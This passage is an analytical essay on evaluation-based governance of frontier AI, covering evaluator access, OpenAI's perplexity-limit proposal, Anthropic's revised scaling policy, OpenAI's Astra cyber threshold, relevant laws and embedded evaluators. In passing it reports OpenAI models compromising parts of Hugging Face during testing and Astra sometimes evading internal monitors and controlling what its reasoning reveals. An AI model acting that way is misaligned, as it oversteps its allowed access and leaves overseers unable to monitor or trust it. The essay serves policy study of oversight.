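| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | See all the internal workings and train the model further | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the tests |

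Under evaluation-based governance, release decisions depend on the tests, which is a reason to give testers AL3 access. Deeper access helps them find hidden abilities, which would raise the 90% in the invented example. More time lets them repeat a suspicious result and discover that it was a mistake, which would lower the 20%. AL3 also increases the risk of leaks and makes more work for the company's staff, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods from other industries.

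Anthropic has since said, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it plans to go further by embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could judge much better whether a test was any good, but they would still have no method for proving that a model has no undiscovered abilities.

### The dispute over perplexity

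In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a trigger that does not require anyone to choose the right task or the right prompt. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. They show the model a text that it has not seen and record the probability p it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Over N tokens,

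log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss. A lower number means better predictions.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures and argued for a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal is attractive because such limits could guard against dangers that nobody has thought to list.

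On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that they did not say where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Developers could at most use perplexity to decide when to stop. To decide when they may continue, somebody would still have to test whether people can monitor the model, and that test could go wrong in the same ways as other evaluations.

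Log-perplexity picks up some important changes. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But the measure misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) observes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

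Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the main point of a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Kaplan concludes, in a line that Faisal quotes, that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Barnett and Thiergart found the same weakness in ordinary tests.

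Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold, especially once a limit had pushed companies to look for improvements elsewhere.

According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to OpenAI's proposal, Kaplan expects a cap to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker.

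Companies would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them seem closer to any fixed limit. Measuring per character would solve this, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had used in training.

Kaplan would still track loss but add an overall capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also wanted "other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan's additions would capture the gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, but they would also bring back the problem of elicitation, because a model that fails to evade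 a monitor in a test may succeed later with better tools.

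## Whether the duty is carried out when a threshold is reached

A test result can trigger a duty only if the developer still has that duty when the result comes in. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Six months later OpenAI's tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest level in the company's own policy, and OpenAI held back part of its work.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

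Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing whenever it could not meet a model's safety requirements. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer does. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the company's two reasons for the change.

Competition is one reason a developer might not carry out the duty. The danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would then lose its ability to do safety research and influence how AI develops.

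The other reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any rule that lets developers judge their own test results has this problem. The heavier the duty, the more a company gains by interpreting an unclear result as below the threshold, and Anthropic's biology results were already unclear. Removing the duty removes this incentive, but another option is to keep the duty and have an outsider judge the results.

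The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The first version had a footnote allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened this considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments had been conditional in principle.

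Many people had understood them differently, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises less than before, and will add stronger safeguards if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Previously it promised strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had weaker ones. It still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever anyone else does. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

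Anthropic also changed the threshold for models that automate AI research. The old policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. When a model reaches it, Anthropic commits only to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims that the company describes as "no hard commitments".

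The main replacement for the pause is disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report that estimates the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. If that decision depends partly on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

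Williams and Freund at first disliked the change and later came to view it more favourably, but they think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have exposed a company to public anger and perhaps action by regulators, while keeping it would have sent a strong signal that the danger was real. Reporting that the risk is too high and then justifying deployment anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's original policy will now weaken theirs without adding the new reports.

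On the other hand, they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. They preferred that a company be honest about what it will not do. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

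I find the honesty argument convincing as a reason to rewrite the policy, but it does not account for how little Anthropic kept.

Williams and Freund suggest promises the company could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. This statement permits a pause but does not require one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the same structure of industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap and Risk Reports.

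### OpenAI slows work on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

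OpenAI put the new restrictions in place before it had proof that Astra met the threshold, following the "act unless ruled out" rule from the previous section, and kept testing. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it described the evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All of them were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During this test, it also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

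Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

This is much stronger evidence than a biology question set can provide. Testers can let a model attack real software in a closed environment, where a success demonstrates the dangerous ability itself, but they cannot let it help make a real weapon. Deciding whether the threshold has been reached still takes some judgement, because it refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's post describes only a few targets.

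All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and the benchmark results reflect the access it planned to give defenders, not the default version of the model. On 7 August, OpenAI had said it would also work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra.

### What the test result changed

OpenAI was already tightening its security when the Astra result came in. In July some of its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face during testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's two-week training pause was mostly a response to that incident rather than to the evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both as reasons for slowing down, but *Path to Astra* ties the pause to the incident.

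| Measure | Cause, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's | The Hugging Face incident |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | The 7 August result |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, beyond training and tests | The 7 August result |
| Largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | Higher safety and security standards, after both events |
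| Limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | The Critical rating |

In response to the result, OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights, isolated the computers it ran on and restricted its access to networks. Automated monitors examined the model's actions and written reasoning. When they found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alerted staff, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold because they did not meet the new standard.

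For outside users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A small group of testers got access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and a programme for defenders was to follow.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model complied with security restrictions better than its predecessor but was also better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Monitoring, one of the safeguards for the release, was therefore weaker against this model than against its predecessor. OpenAI's policy let the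 company decide whether the safeguards as a whole were sufficient, and it decided they were.

Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. The case is good evidence that a company will accept a delay of some weeks when a test result requires one. It is much weaker evidence about a long pause, because OpenAI knew how to build most of the safeguards it needed and a recent embarrassing incident had given it other reasons to build them. Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew its promise when it faced requirements that it thought no company could meet alone.

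OpenAI also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect what future models can do. The revision could make the duties stricter, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, can rewrite them before the next model reaches a threshold.

### What the law adds

A law can stop a company from abandoning a duty when it becomes expensive, and place the same duty on its competitors. The three main laws and codes that address catastrophic risk from AI only partly do this.

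| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Who sets the capability threshold | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Mainly a model trained with more than 10^25 operations | The developer | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | The developer | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
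| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The developer | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

All three rules rely mainly on computation to decide which developers they cover. A threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some of the powerful models it is meant to cover, since most of the 2026 Claude models reportedly fell below it.

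The European code comes closest to evaluation-based governance. A developer that signs it must define risk tiers, decide in advance which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks also apply to developers that do not sign. The Commission can therefore challenge a developer's judgement, although it does not set the threshold.

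California's law lets a company change the framework it has to comply with, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, since it announced the change and explained it at length. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so a state may not be able to enforce a promise in its better-known policy.

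Both states also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These duties are easier to enforce than one that depends on interpreting a test, but they begin only after something has gone wrong, which is too late to prevent the first accident.

Illinois has gone further in checking compliance. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor could then find that a company had ignored its own threshold, though this would not show whether the threshold was a good one.

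Williams and Freund argued that if competition makes a pause impossible, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, be campaigning hard for rules that bind everyone. They thought it was doing less than this reasoning implied. Karnofsky answered that sufficient regulation did not look likely.

### What embedded evaluators can check and publish

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information.

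This access has already led to a disagreement about a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but they thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They could make that judgement because Anthropic had given them a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data, which gave them much more evidence than an outsider would have had from the public version.

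Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, though. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also reported that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not settle the question.

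OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are narrower.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitors.
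- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These assessments could show whether a safeguard works, but none is mainly about whether OpenAI has correctly judged a model to be above or below a capability threshold.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its publishing terms with OpenAI, which resemble Anthropic's with one addition. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The addition is that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee's claim that managers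 ignored a test result might therefore be left out of the report, although readers could learn that something was missing.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. The programme is still a clear improvement on June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to give approval before METR (2026) could publish its post on evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol.

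Each company has so far negotiated these terms with the people who are supposed to check it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. It also wrote that it remained responsible for the safety of its models. An evaluator who believes a threshold has been crossed can say so publicly, subject to the redactions, but the company still decides whether to stop.
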